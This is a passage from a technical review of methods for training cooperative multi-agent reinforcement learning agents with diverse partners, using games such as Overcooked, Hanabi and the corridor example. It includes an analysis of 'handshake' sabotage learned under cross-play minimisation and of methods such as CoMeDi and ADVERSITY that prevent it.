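where φ_k records whether, or how often, event k happened at that step, and w_k is its weight. Only the weights change between versions. In their game Monster-Hunt, for example, two agents each score 5 for catching a monster together, 2 for eating an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. Ordinary training rarely leads to joint hunting. When the weights for apples and for meeting the monster alone were zero, the agents learned to go to the same square and wait for the monster. Further training with the original reward turned this into a better strategy, in which they met first and then walked towards the monster together.

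Tang and colleagues also trained an adaptive agent on half of the policies they had found and tested it with the other half. With an unseen partner that hunted jointly, the agent took part in 20.9 joint catches per episode and ate 3.3 apples. With one that only ate apples, it made 2.7 joint catches and ate 13.6 apples, so it responded to its partner. In a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, it adapted even when the other player switched from competitive to cooperative halfway through an episode. It then scored 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a purely cooperative agent and 1.1 for a purely competitive one.

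These tests were fairly easy, because the unseen policies in Monster-Hunt came from the same procedure and covered the same four styles as the training policies. Results also varied widely with some partners. With one partner that always headed for the monster, joint catches averaged 16.3, with a standard deviation of 19.2.

### Partners with goals of their own

Yu and colleagues, whose team includes some of the same researchers, used random rewards to prepare an agent for people who don't play purely for points. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but the tomatoes are further away. Mixing the two ingredients in one soup earns nothing. All the partners that fictitious co-play produced cooked only onions, so the main agent learned to do the same. When it met a cook who preferred tomatoes, it added onions to the tomato soup and ruined it.

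Their method, hidden-utility self-play, trains agents in pairs. One agent receives the ordinary game reward, and the other receives a reward R_w with random weights, which its teammate can't see. The second agent then joins the set of partners for the main agent. In the three kitchens that serve only onion soup, the weights come from these lists:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0 or 10 |
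| Taking a plate from the dispenser | 0 or 10 |
| Taking a finished soup from the pot | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10 or 0 |
| Ordinary game reward | 0 or 1 |

There are 216 combinations. In one of them, taking a plate has a weight of 10 and everything else has a weight of 0, so the reward is simply

R_w = 10 × (number of plates taken).

An agent with this reward earns 300 for fetching 30 plates, even if nobody delivers a soup. It has to put each plate down before it can take another, so it should leave plates around the kitchen. The main agent can't rely on it to cook, but can save time by using the plates it has left out.

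Many reward combinations lead to nearly the same behaviour. Adding a penalty for deliveries, for example, would hardly affect an agent that only fetches plates. Yu and colleagues therefore trained 36 agents with random rewards, counted how often each event happened when the agents played, and kept the 18 whose counts differed most. They added 18 partners from six ordinary training runs, saving each run's agent at three stages as in fictitious co-play.

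Keeping all 36 agents with random rewards, instead of removing duplicates, lowered the main agent's score with a human proxy in Counter Circuit from about 107 to between 80 and 89, depending on which cook it controlled. The ordinary partners helped too, since the main agent scored 94 to 100 when all its training partners had random rewards. The variety of partners also made training harder. With only 50 or 100 games running in parallel, training became unstable and failed completely in three of the five kitchens, so the researchers used 300.

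The benefit was largest when the test partner behaved unusually. In Distant Tomato, with a scripted cook that only put tomatoes in the pot, the agent scored 278, or about 14 soups. Agents from three other two-stage methods scored between 16 and 23, or about one soup. In Counter Circuit, with a cook that kept leaving plates on the counters, the agent scored 79, compared with 53 to 57 for the other methods. But in Coordination Ring, with a cook that left onions everywhere, it scored 121, slightly below the best alternative's 124. With human proxies in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored about the same as the best alternative.

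The scripted cooks differed more from the training partners than the training partners did from each other, measured by how often different events happened. But the designers had included tomatoes in the list of events, so they had anticipated the preference that produced the most impressive result. A habit that no event describes, such as always walking clockwise, would be much less likely to appear among the training partners.

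Yu and colleagues proved that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward could produce it. This gives the method only limited support, because the proof allows a different reward for every action in every situation, while the method uses only a few weights. The proof also doesn't cover people who change their strategy as they learn how the agent plays.

### How the random weights are chosen

Randomly chosen reward weights can miss large parts of the possible range. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) compared several ways of choosing them in Overcooked. Agents got extra rewards for six things, including picking up a plate and standing near a pot, with weights between 0 and 10. One method divided each weight's range into ten slices and used every slice once, so ten sets of weights covered the whole range.

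Each of the ten main agents trained with its own set of weights and its own group of partners. The main agents then acted as one by voting on every action. The test partners had learned with standard multi-agent PPO and unknown random weights. The table shows scores from the ordinary game reward in three kitchens.

| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
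| Ten agents voting, standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten agents voting, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten agents voting, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

Varied rewards helped in all three kitchens, and evenly spread weights helped more than random ones. But the rewards don't account for the whole improvement, because voting alone more than tripled the score in Random3. The lack of voting also explains much of hidden-utility self-play's poor results. That method used a single agent, and its scores are close to those of the single agent with standard weights.

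Covering the whole range of weights wasn't essential. Powell and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which weights would lead to high scores. The weights selected this way covered only 63% of the range, compared with 97% for the evenly spread weights, but the resulting agents scored 123.2, 59.3 and 78.5 in the three kitchens. This suggests that partners need to be competent as well as different.

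### Making some situations costly

A designer can also vary partners by discouraging them from entering particular situations. In Kang and colleagues' method, State-Blocked Coordination, the training program picks a state that has come up earlier in training and penalises the partner for getting close to it. The partner's reward becomes

r′ = r − α Σ 1 / (distance to blocked state + ε),

where the sum covers all the blocked states, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With α = 0.1, a partner at a distance of 1 from a blocked state loses about 0.1 per step, and one at a distance of 4 loses about 0.025.

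The rules of the game stay the same, and the partner can still enter the blocked state, but it has a reason to look for another way to do the task. In the corridor, blocking the state with both players on the left would produce a partner that goes right. In Coordination Ring, blocking one part of the loop can lead the partner to take a different route. One network plays the role of all these partners, because its input includes the list of blocked states.

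Some states are hard to avoid without failing at the task. For example, a cook that can't go near the plates can deliver very little soup. The program therefore estimates how much each block lowers the partner's expected return, ΔV, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so the choice is random at first and gradually favours less harmful blocks. By the end, a block that lowers the return by 3 points is about a twelfth as likely to be chosen as one that lowers it by 0.5. Hidden-utility self-play, by contrast, deliberately includes partners that are no use at the task.

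Kang and colleagues train the main agent and the partner network at the same time, rather than freezing the partners first. The main agent plays half its episodes with blocked partners and half with copies of itself. The partner network learns only from games with its own copies, so it isn't rewarded for adopting the main agent's conventions, which gives much the same protection as freezing.

In the task with four destinations, the method scored 957 in cross-play, while the best alternative, fictitious co-play, scored 236. The method also had the highest cross-play scores in Overcooked, including 316 in Coordination Ring and 168 in Counter Circuit, where the best alternatives scored 175 and 107. The blocked partners seem to account for most of the gain, since removing them reduced the Counter Circuit score to 38, close to the 32 of plain self-play. Removing the copies of the main agent reduced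 the score to 69, and choosing blocks at random reduced it to 119.

These cross-play partners came from other runs of the same method, which makes this the mildest of the common tests. Kang and colleagues report that their method also did best with partners from other methods. However, they tuned their own method for each environment and used the published versions of the others, which may have widened the margin. Careful tuning can make a large difference. Yu and colleagues' versions of two older methods scored 96 and 109 with a human proxy in Counter Circuit, when the best published result had been about 55. Tuning less easily explains a gap as large as the one in the four-destination task.

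Another option is to vary the environment. Kang and colleagues tested a method that trains on many kitchen layouts. It came second in Coordination Ring but scored only 52 in Counter Circuit, despite training for 3 billion steps, 100 times as many as State-Blocked Coordination. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this with partner diversity, varying the environment both when creating the partners and when training the main agent with them.

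### Partners with human limits

Half-trained partners may not make the same mistakes as people. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, researchers at the University of Exeter instead limit how quickly and accurately partners can see and act. All partners have the ordinary reward and differ only in these limits.

The game is a version of Lunar Lander in which two players land a spacecraft together. The main agent controls the main engine, and its partner controls the side thrusters. The partner sees the game with a typical delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its actions take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. It then has to pause before starting a new action. It also doesn't notice small changes in speed and tilt until they add up to a certain percentage, which differs between partners.

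The researchers checked whether these limits made the partners more like people. Twenty volunteers played the game alone, as did agents with and without the limits. The volunteers pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, compared with 1.62 for the limited agents and 6.12 for the unlimited ones. The limited agents were closer to people on 15 of 22 measures of behaviour. They were less realistic in other ways, such as how long they left the controls alone, and they varied less than people did in how long they fired the main engine.

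The researchers then trained main agents with 45 partners each, either limited partners or partners from fictitious co-play or population-based training. The methods performed practically the same when tested with partners from procedures that neither agent being compared had trained with. The agent trained with limited partners averaged 4.0 points more than the fictitious co-play agent and 4.5 points less than the population-based one, both within the margin of error.

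The agent scored 203 with unseen limited partners, about 21 points more than the fictitious co-play agent, but it had practised with partners of that kind. It scored higher with the other kinds of partner, averaging 267, while the other agents scored lower with unfamiliar kinds than with familiar ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that it generalises better, because limited partners were the hardest for every agent.

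So far, human-like limits have made the partners more realistic but have not improved the main agent. These limits could still prove useful with people, but the researchers had not yet run the planned 100-person study when they published these results in October 2026.

### Teammates with different learning algorithms

The experiment closest to the football system's method explorers is Rotating Policy Training, which LeRoy and Kolb (2025) tested in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*. Their game has two drones that chase moving targets and two observers that help the drones see them. Each of the four agents has three policies, which learn with different algorithms:

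- PPO, the algorithm that the football system's main agent uses
- DQN, which estimates the return from each possible action and usually takes the best one
- A2C, which learns a policy and a value function as PPO does, but without PPO's limit on how far the policy can move

At the start of each episode, the program picks a policy at random for each agent. A PPO policy therefore has three PPO teammates in only one episode out of 27. All the policies keep learning. LeRoy and Kolb use the PPO policies as the final team.

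They compared this team with one trained by independent PPO, in which each agent has its own PPO network and always plays with the same three teammates. To test each team with an unfamiliar partner, they replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode with a policy trained by double DQN, a version of DQN less prone to overestimating returns.

| Training method | Average with own team | Average with a double-DQN teammate | Standard deviation with that teammate |
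|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125.1 | 129.4 | 153.7 |
| Rotating Policy Training | 153.4 | 174.5 | 180.3 |

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the 45-point difference is not statistically significant because the standard deviations are so large. But a standard deviation shows how much individual episodes vary, and the uncertainty in an average also depends on the number of episodes, which they don't report. With about 106 independent episodes per method, a difference this large would just reach the usual threshold for significance. Even thousands of episodes would show only that one trained team was better than another, and a different seed might reverse the order. The result is therefore best read as inconclusive, not as evidence that the two methods are equally good.

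Independent PPO did no worse with the stranger than with its own team. Varied teammates had no visible failure to fix, so even without the noise this would be a poor test of whether they help. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent PPO avoids private conventions because each agent's teammates keep changing as they learn. But changing teammates can't always prevent such conventions, since independent PPO was also the self-play method that did so badly in Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests. Alternatively, the drones and observers may have such distinct jobs that they have little to agree on.

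The test shows that an agent can sometimes cope with a teammate that uses an algorithm it didn't encounter in training. It provides little evidence about other unfamiliar teammates, because double DQN is closely related to DQN, which Rotating Policy Training had already used, and three of the four agents were still familiar. It also can't show whether any gain justified the extra training. Rotating Policy Training took 9 million steps, compared with 3 million for independent PPO, so that each policy would get the same amount of practice.

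A more informative experiment would give independent PPO the same 9 million steps and add a team that rotates among three PPO policies with different seeds. If mixing algorithms still did better over several training runs, the algorithms would be the likely reason. Without that comparison, any advantage could come just from having more teammates.

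## Rewarding difference directly and writing partners from descriptions

Changing the seed, reward or learning algorithm may not produce a new way of playing, and the designer finds out only after training. Other methods measure how much the partners differ and train them to increase that measure. It is hard to choose a measure that rises only when the partners differ in a way that matters to the main agent.

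### A bonus for disagreeing

Maximum entropy population-based training, which Rui Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, rewards a group of partners for acting differently in the same situation. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, set out its objective before comparing it with a newer method. With K partners, the population's average policy is

π̄(a | o) = (1/K) Σ π_k(a | o),

which is the probability of action a when a randomly chosen partner sees observation o. The entropy of a policy, H, is −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of its actions. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Each partner plays with a copy of itself, and at every step it earns

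r + ηH(π̄),

where r is the ordinary reward and η sets the size of the bonus. Teiletche and colleagues used values of η between 0.001 and 0.005.

The bonus has two parts:

H(π̄) = average of H(π_k) + JSD(π₁, …, π_K).

The average of H(π_k) measures how random each partner is on its own, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the partners disagree with one another. This distinction matters, for example, in the corridor game, where two players pass safely only if they choose the same side. Entropies here are in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1.

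| Two partners | Own randomness | Disagreement | H(π̄) | Score with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both toss a coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One always goes left, the other always right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two partners that choose their actions by tossing a coin earn the same bonus as two partners with opposite conventions. Only the ordinary reward favours the conventions, because tossing a coin leads to collisions. When an action doesn't affect the score, as when a cook is waiting for soup, a partner can therefore collect the bonus by moving at random.

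The main agent then trains with the finished partners and meets the difficult ones more often. The program ranks the partners from 1 (easiest) to K (hardest) by how well the main agent scores with them. It then picks each partner with probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With four partners and β = 1, their shares of the episodes are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The hardest partner gets 40% even if it is only slightly harder than the others, whereas the football system's softmax would treat them almost equally.

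### Different routes, same strategy

Trajectory diversity, a 2021 method from Andrei Lupu and colleagues, compares whole games instead of single actions. Let P_k(τ) be the probability that partner k's game follows the trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners is

JSD = H(average of the P_k) − average of H(P_k).

Subtracting the partners' own entropy removes the reward for pure randomness. The divergence is zero if all the partners produce the same games with the same frequencies. It reaches its maximum, log K, if a single game is always enough to tell which partner played it.

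But two partners can be easy to tell apart without differing in any important way. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh give an example from Overcooked in which two teams divide the cooking the same way but walk around the kitchen by different routes. Their trajectories never match, so the divergence is at its maximum, yet both teams would score as well as before if they exchanged a cook. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), Cui, Lupu and colleagues compare this to a robot that is supposed to learn different ways of walking but instead wiggles a finger at different moments. A long game allows so much trivial variation that a training program can raise the divergence almost indefinitely without finding a new strategy.

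Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call these differences superficial and show how they can mislead the main agent. Suppose two players score only if they meet at the same landmark, A or B. A set of partners that all reach A by very different winding paths could have higher trajectory diversity than a set in which some walk straight to A and others straight to B. The main agent can score perfectly with the first set by always going to A, but it would then fail with any unfamiliar partner who goes to B.

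### Training partners to be incompatible

Sarkar and colleagues' example suggests a better test. If exchanging players between two teams leaves the score unchanged, the differences between the teams probably don't matter. Cross-play minimisation applies this test during training, by rewarding a new partner for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners that already exist. For existing partners π₁, …, π_n, the new partner π maximises

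J(π, π) − λ max J(π, π_j),

where the maximum is over the existing partners and λ sets the size of the penalty. Only the most compatible existing partner counts, because one good match is enough to make the newcomer redundant.

In the corridor, suppose the existing partner always goes left and the new one goes left with probability p. The new partner scores p² + (1 − p)² with a copy and p with the existing partner, so its objective is

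p² + (1 − p)² − λp.

With λ = 0.25, the objective is 0.75 if the newcomer always goes left, 0.375 if it tosses a coin and 1 if it always goes right. Going right is best, as intended. However, training moves in small steps, and the slope of the objective, 4p − 2 − λ, is positive when p, the probability of going left, is above about 0.56. A newcomer that starts above 0.56 therefore still ends up going left. A larger λ makes this less likely, and at λ = 2 the newcomer ends up going right wherever it starts.

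A very large penalty causes a different problem, because the newcomer can then gain more by failing with others than by succeeding with its own copy. Rahman and colleagues saw this in a foraging game in their 2024 work on minimum coverage sets. They had to set the penalty's weight as low as 0.08 for one such method, because larger weights tended to produce partners that played badly even with the agents they had trained with.

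That method was LIPO, from Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (2023). It trains a set of partners to score well with their own teammates and badly with each other's. The argument for it is that incompatibility depends on the score and so reflects the goal of the task, whereas a measure based only on states and actions has no information about the goal and may lead to many variations on one solution.

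Sarkar and colleagues justify the objective by asking how well a set of partners represents the strangers that the main agent may meet. For each possible stranger, they find the partner in the set that would score highest with it, and then average those scores. If 60% of strangers go left in the corridor and 40% go right, a set containing only a left-goer scores 0.6. Adding a right-goer improves this by at least

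(share of strangers who play like the newcomer) × (newcomer's score with its copy − its best score with the existing partners),

which is 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.4. The training objective leaves out the share of strangers, because the designer doesn't know it. This omission matters a great deal, because an agent can be incompatible with everyone in ways that no stranger would ever imitate.

### Secret handshakes and sabotage

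Suppose the players pass each other ten times, and the existing partner always goes left. A newcomer could follow this rule:

- Go right on the first pass.
- If the other player also went right, go left on the remaining nine passes.
- If the other player went left, go right on the remaining nine.

The newcomer scores 10 with a copy of itself and 0 with the left-goer, with which it collides every time. Cross-play minimisation therefore rates it as highly as an agent that always goes right. But after the first pass, the newcomer and its copy both go left, which is also the left-goer's convention. The newcomer could have scored 9 with the left-goer, but it collides on purpose.

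Sarkar and colleagues call the opening move a handshake, because the agent uses it to test whether its partner is its own copy. In their Overcooked example, a cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. Its own copy would pick the plate up, so if the plate stays there, the cook treats the game as cross-play, where training rewards a low score, and sabotages it. A handshake barely lowers the self-play score, and it may be hard to spot, since training can produce it in parts of the game where many actions are equally good.

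Cui and colleagues measured how common sabotage is in Hanabi, the cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. They built a simple version of LIPO that trained new agents to differ from an existing one. In about a quarter of the games, the new agent played with the existing agent and received the reward with its sign reversed. In the rest, it played with a copy of itself and received the ordinary reward. They counted a play as sabotage only if the hints the agent had received proved that the card was unplayable.

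The new agents scored about 24 out of 25 with their copies. They scored essentially zero with the agents they had trained to differ from, and sabotaged those games an average of 1.1 to 2.4 times each. A Hanabi team scores zero if it makes three misplays, so deliberate misplays end the game quickly. The agents also sabotaged games with partners they had not met in training, an average of 1.6 times per game.

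A main agent gains little from such partners. It can score with them only by finding the right handshake by chance, and unfamiliar partners won't require that handshake.

### Mixed play in CoMeDi

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, makes sabotage costly by changing partners during the game. In what they call mixed play, the opening moves come partly from games with an existing partner. At a random moment, the program switches both seats to the new agent without notice, and counts only the reward earned after that. As Teiletche and colleagues write it, the full objective is

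J(π, π) − λ_XP J(π, π_j) + λ_MP J_MP(π, π_j),

where π_j is the most compatible existing partner and J_MP is the score from mixed play. The weights in the original code are 0.25 for λ_XP and 1 for λ_MP.

Suppose that in the ten-pass corridor the switch comes after the first pass, on which the newcomer went right and the existing partner went left. A copy of the newcomer takes over the existing partner's seat. It sees that the other player went right, so it follows its rule and goes left from now on. The player in the other seat sees that its partner went left, so it keeps going right. They collide on all nine remaining passes and score 0, because after the switch a strange opening no longer means that failure will be rewarded. An agent that always goes right would score 9 in the same situation, so the objective now favours the honest convention over the handshake.

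CoMeDi's main agent plays with copies of itself while learning to imitate recordings of each partner playing with its own copy. It therefore sees every partner's convention in use but doesn't have to earn a reward alongside the partners. As Teiletche and colleagues point out, this covers only the conventions already in the set of partners.

CoMeDi needs many extra games for training. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) replaces the mixed-play games with self-play simulated by a learned model of the game, starting from positions reached in cross-play. This discourages sabotage for the same reason mixed-play does, and requires fewer real games.

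### Off-belief learning in ADVERSITY

Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, prevents handshakes by making it impossible for the new agent to tell who its partner is. It builds on off-belief learning, an earlier method for stopping Hanabi agents from inventing arbitrary codes.

Suppose an untrained agent happens to hint "red" slightly more often when its partner's first card is playable. Self-play strengthens this habit, just as it strengthens the habit of going left in the corridor. Soon "red" means "play your first card", although the hint contains no such information.

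Off-belief learning prevents this by scoring each action in an imaginary game. After the agent chooses an action, the program draws new hidden cards that fit what the agent has seen, assuming all earlier moves were random. It then applies the action and works out the partner's response with those cards. If the first card is no longer playable, the red hint earns nothing. At the start of the game, a hint that a card is a 1 still works, because every 1 is playable. Agents trained this way learn to rely on what hints actually reveal. Repeating the process in levels, with each level's beliefs based on the level below instead of on random play, allows more skilful conventions.

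With probability λ, ADVERSITY substitutes the existing agent into this imaginary game. It draws hidden cards as though the existing agent had made all the earlier moves, lets that agent choose the next move, and reverses the reward. Otherwise, it scores the action as usual. ADVERSITY makes this random choice at every step, after the new agent has acted, so the new agent can't fail on purpose only when the reward will be reversed. It has to look for actions that its own copy would interpret correctly and the existing agent would misinterpret. Cui and colleagues start with λ = 0.25 and lower it to zero over seven levels.

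They tested the method with four existing agents. The table compares it with the simple version of LIPO.

| Existing agent | Score with it: simple LIPO | Score with it: ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game: simple LIPO | Sabotages per game: ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers number hints | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Prefers colour hints | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Imitates human games | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
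| Off-belief learning | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

ADVERSITY's agents misplayed about as rarely as ordinary off-belief agents do with their own copies, and they also scored about 24 in self-play. Their games with other partners are the best evidence that they had found real conventions. One agent was trained to differ from the agent that prefers number hints, and it learned to use colours to point out playable cards. It scored only 2.2 with the number-hinting agent, but about 20 with both the colour-hinting agent and the off-belief one. The corresponding LIPO agent scored no more than 1.1 with any of these three partners.

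The conventions weren't always reproducible. When Cui and colleagues repeated the training with new seeds, the agents trained to differ from the number-hinting one scored an average of 24.1 with each other, but those trained to differ from the off-belief agent averaged only 8.3.

ADVERSITY requires a turn-based game in which everyone sees every action. Sarkar and colleagues say it wouldn't work in Overcooked, because both cooks see the whole kitchen and there is no hidden information to reinterpret. ADVERSITY also takes so much computing that Cui and colleagues don't expect it to produce large sets of partners. They designed it mainly to supply partners for testing and didn't train a main agent with those partners, so their experiments can't show how much such training would help.

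### Diverse, specialised and overfit

A year after LIPO, its creators, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, asked what makes a partner useful to train with. Their paper, *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), describes a set of partners with three measures based on some characteristic x of each finished game. Their tests use a version of Overcooked with several recipes, where x is the recipe the team completed.

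- **Diversity** is the entropy of x over the whole set of partners.
- **Specialisation** is minus the average entropy of x for each partner's own team.
- **Overfitness** is the failure rate when the partners play with an oracle generalist, an agent that should be able to cooperate with any reasonable partner.

Suppose there are four recipes and four partners. If each partner's team always cooks the same recipe, and no two teams share one, diversity is 2 bits and specialisation is 0, its highest value. If every team picks a recipe at random, diversity is still 2 bits, but specialisation is −2. The main agent has more to learn from the specialists, because it has to work out which recipe each one cooks.

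Diversity and specialisation add up to the amount of information that the recipe gives about which partner was cooking. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence again, applied to results instead of movements, so it ignores differences in the partners' routes. But the designer has to know in advance that the recipe is the result that matters. Measuring overfitness also requires an agent that can already do what the main agent is supposed to learn, so overfitness is more useful for research than for building a new system.

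Cross-play minimisation produced diverse, specialised partners, but they overfit and so failed even with the generalist. Mixed play reduced this problem, but Charakorn and colleagues warn that it can also make partners less specialised. An agent that has to recover from any position may commit less to one way of playing.

The proposed solution, SpecTRL, leaves the original partners unchanged and extracts the useful part of their behaviour. A new partner trains with an original one and earns the ordinary game reward. It can score only if the original cooperates, so it should learn the original's recipe without having to copy its tendency not to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. A second version also trains the new partner to imitate the actions the original would take in the situations the new partner encounters, which makes training more stable and preserves more of the diversity. Main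 agents trained with the extracted partners were more robust than those trained with the originals. The results suggest that the strategies LIPO finds can be useful even when the partners that use them are poor training partners.

### How many partners are enough

A set of honest, incompatible partners may still include more partners than the main agent needs, or leave out one that it does need. Rahman and colleagues use the minimum coverage set to define what is enough. A best response to a partner is a policy that scores as high as possible with that partner. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response.

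A partner can go left with any probability, so a single pass through the corridor has infinitely many possible partners. But going left is a best response to every partner that goes left at least half the time, and going right is a best response to all the others. The minimum coverage set therefore has only two policies, and two training partners, one for each side, are enough to teach both.

This gives a different goal from incompatibility, as one of Rahman and colleagues' games shows. Two players each walk to one of four corners and receive a joint reward that depends on which corners they reach.

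| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner that goes to any corner is to go there too, so the minimum coverage set has four policies. LIPO would ideally find a partner for each corner. Its objective is the sum of the scores on the diagonal minus α times the sum of all the other scores, which gives

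10 + 10 + 8 + 8 − 48α = 36 − 48α.

Now suppose it finds two partners that go to A and two that go to B. They all score 10 with their own teammates. Each also scores 10 with the teammate of its duplicate and 0 with the other two, for a total of

40 − 40α.

This is higher for every positive α, so LIPO's objective favors the duplicates whatever the weight, even though they are perfectly compatible with each other. This happens because partners that go to C and D score lower with their own teammates and fairly well with partners that go to A and B.

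A main agent trained with the duplicates has no reason to learn to go to C or D. With an unfamiliar partner that goes to C or D, it would probably go to A or B and score 6 instead of 8. If it could recognise its partner and all four kinds of partner were equally common, it would average 8, compared with 9 for an agent that had learned all four responses.

CoMeDi's penalty counts only the most compatible existing partner, so it can do better here with the right penalty weight, λ. Once the set contains A and B, a partner for C scores 8 − 6λ and another for A scores 10 − 10λ, leaving aside mixed play. The partner for C scores higher only if λ is above 0.5, which is twice the weight in the original code.

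Rahman and colleagues' own method, L-BRDiv, trains policies in pairs, each made up of a partner and its intended teammate. It maximises the pairs' scores while requiring each pair to score better together, by at least a small margin, than the partner does with any other teammate or the teammate does with any other partner. Duplicates fail this condition because exchanging their teammates makes no difference to the score. Partners that go to C satisfy it because 8 is greater than 6. The method raises the penalty for any comparison that fails the condition and lowers it towards zero once the comparison passes, so partners aren't rewarded for becoming more incompatible than necessary.

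L-BRDiv found partners for all four corners, while LIPO and a similar method, BRDiv, did not. In a foraging game with six orders for collecting three objects, L-BRDiv found four of the orders in one run and five in each of the other three, more than the alternatives. Rahman and colleagues then trained main agents with each method's partners and tested them with hand-written partners. L-BRDiv's main agents did significantly better in three of the four games. In the fourth, players who chose different corners scored nothing, so making partners incompatible was the right goal, and all three methods found partners for every corner.

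The method doesn't prevent sabotage. Rahman and colleagues argue that a fully general method shouldn't rule it out, since a real teammate might behave that way. Including saboteurs in a small set of partners seems wasteful if the main agent is meant to work with people who want it to succeed. The designer also has to choose the number of partners in advance, and the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of that number.

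### Writing partners from descriptions

PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces these numerical measures with a language model's knowledge of how people might play. A person watching two cooks take different routes to the onions would probably describe both as fetching onions. PopGen therefore looks for partners whose descriptions differ, then turns those descriptions into programs.

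PopGen gives the language model, Gemini 3 Flash, a description of the game and asks for different ways to play it, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot. A model tends to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so PopGen requests several suggestions at a time, each with an estimated probability, which encourages the model to include less obvious ones. It collects about twice as many as it needs, then asks the model to combine them into a shorter list of the best.

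Teiletche and colleagues measured diversity by converting each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaging the distances between the embeddings. For quality, a language model graded how realistic, relevant and specific each description was, for a total out of 15. PopGen scored 0.73 for diversity and 12.7 for quality. Descriptions requested separately scored higher for quality, at 14.5, but much lower for diversity, at 0.45.

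The next stage turns each description into a partner:

1. The language model writes a Python function that chooses an action from what the partner observes.
2. The function plays several games from different starting positions, with a fixed scripted teammate.
3. A model that can interpret images looks at screenshots and records of each game and judges whether the partner behaved as described. The share of games that pass is the partner's adherence.
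4. If adherence is too low, another model works out what went wrong and advises the first, which rewrites the function.

After at most five attempts, the program keeps the version with the highest adherence. In one case, the first version of a foraging partner confused north with south. The advice led to a version that corrected this, took account of where its teammate was heading and stayed with a target for three steps instead of switching back and forth. Across the four games, refinement raised average adherence from 57% to 66% in starting positions not used for the rewriting, so about a third of the games played still didn't match the description.

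Teiletche and colleagues also tried having the language model write a reward function for each description and training a neural network with it, as an earlier method called SemDiv does. The resulting partners followed the descriptions in only 43% of games, and main agents trained with them scored lower in all four games. In the foraging game, adherence was 13%, compared with 61% for partners written as code. As in StarCraft, rewarding a style often failed to produce it. Writing a partner as code took about 8 seconds, while training a network took 48 minutes.

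### PopGen's results in four games

The main agent learned with PPO and four frozen PopGen partners, meeting the harder ones more often under the same ranking rule as in maximum entropy training. Teiletche and colleagues tested it in four two-player games:

- In Point-Mass Rendezvous, the players score 2 if they meet at the same one of four landmarks.
- In Level-Based Foraging, they collect food, some of which requires both players. Collecting everything scores 1.
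- In Predator–Prey, a player can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5, or both can catch a stag together for 2.
- In Overcooked, they share a large kitchen in which either cook can do any job. They earn points for each step in making a soup, so the scores aren't comparable with those from other versions.

Each game had four hand-written test partners, which the language model never saw. The table shows each method's worst-case score, which is the main agent's score with the test partner it did worst with in each run, averaged over five runs. It also shows the standard deviation between runs.

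| Source of training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator–Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Self-play with different seeds | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

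PopGen had the highest worst-case score in every game, but its lead was clear only in Predator–Prey. In Rendezvous, it practically tied with CoMeDi. In Overcooked, its standard deviation was larger than its average, so some runs did well and others almost completely failed. With only five runs, its 20-point lead over CoMeDi was no larger than the lead's standard error.

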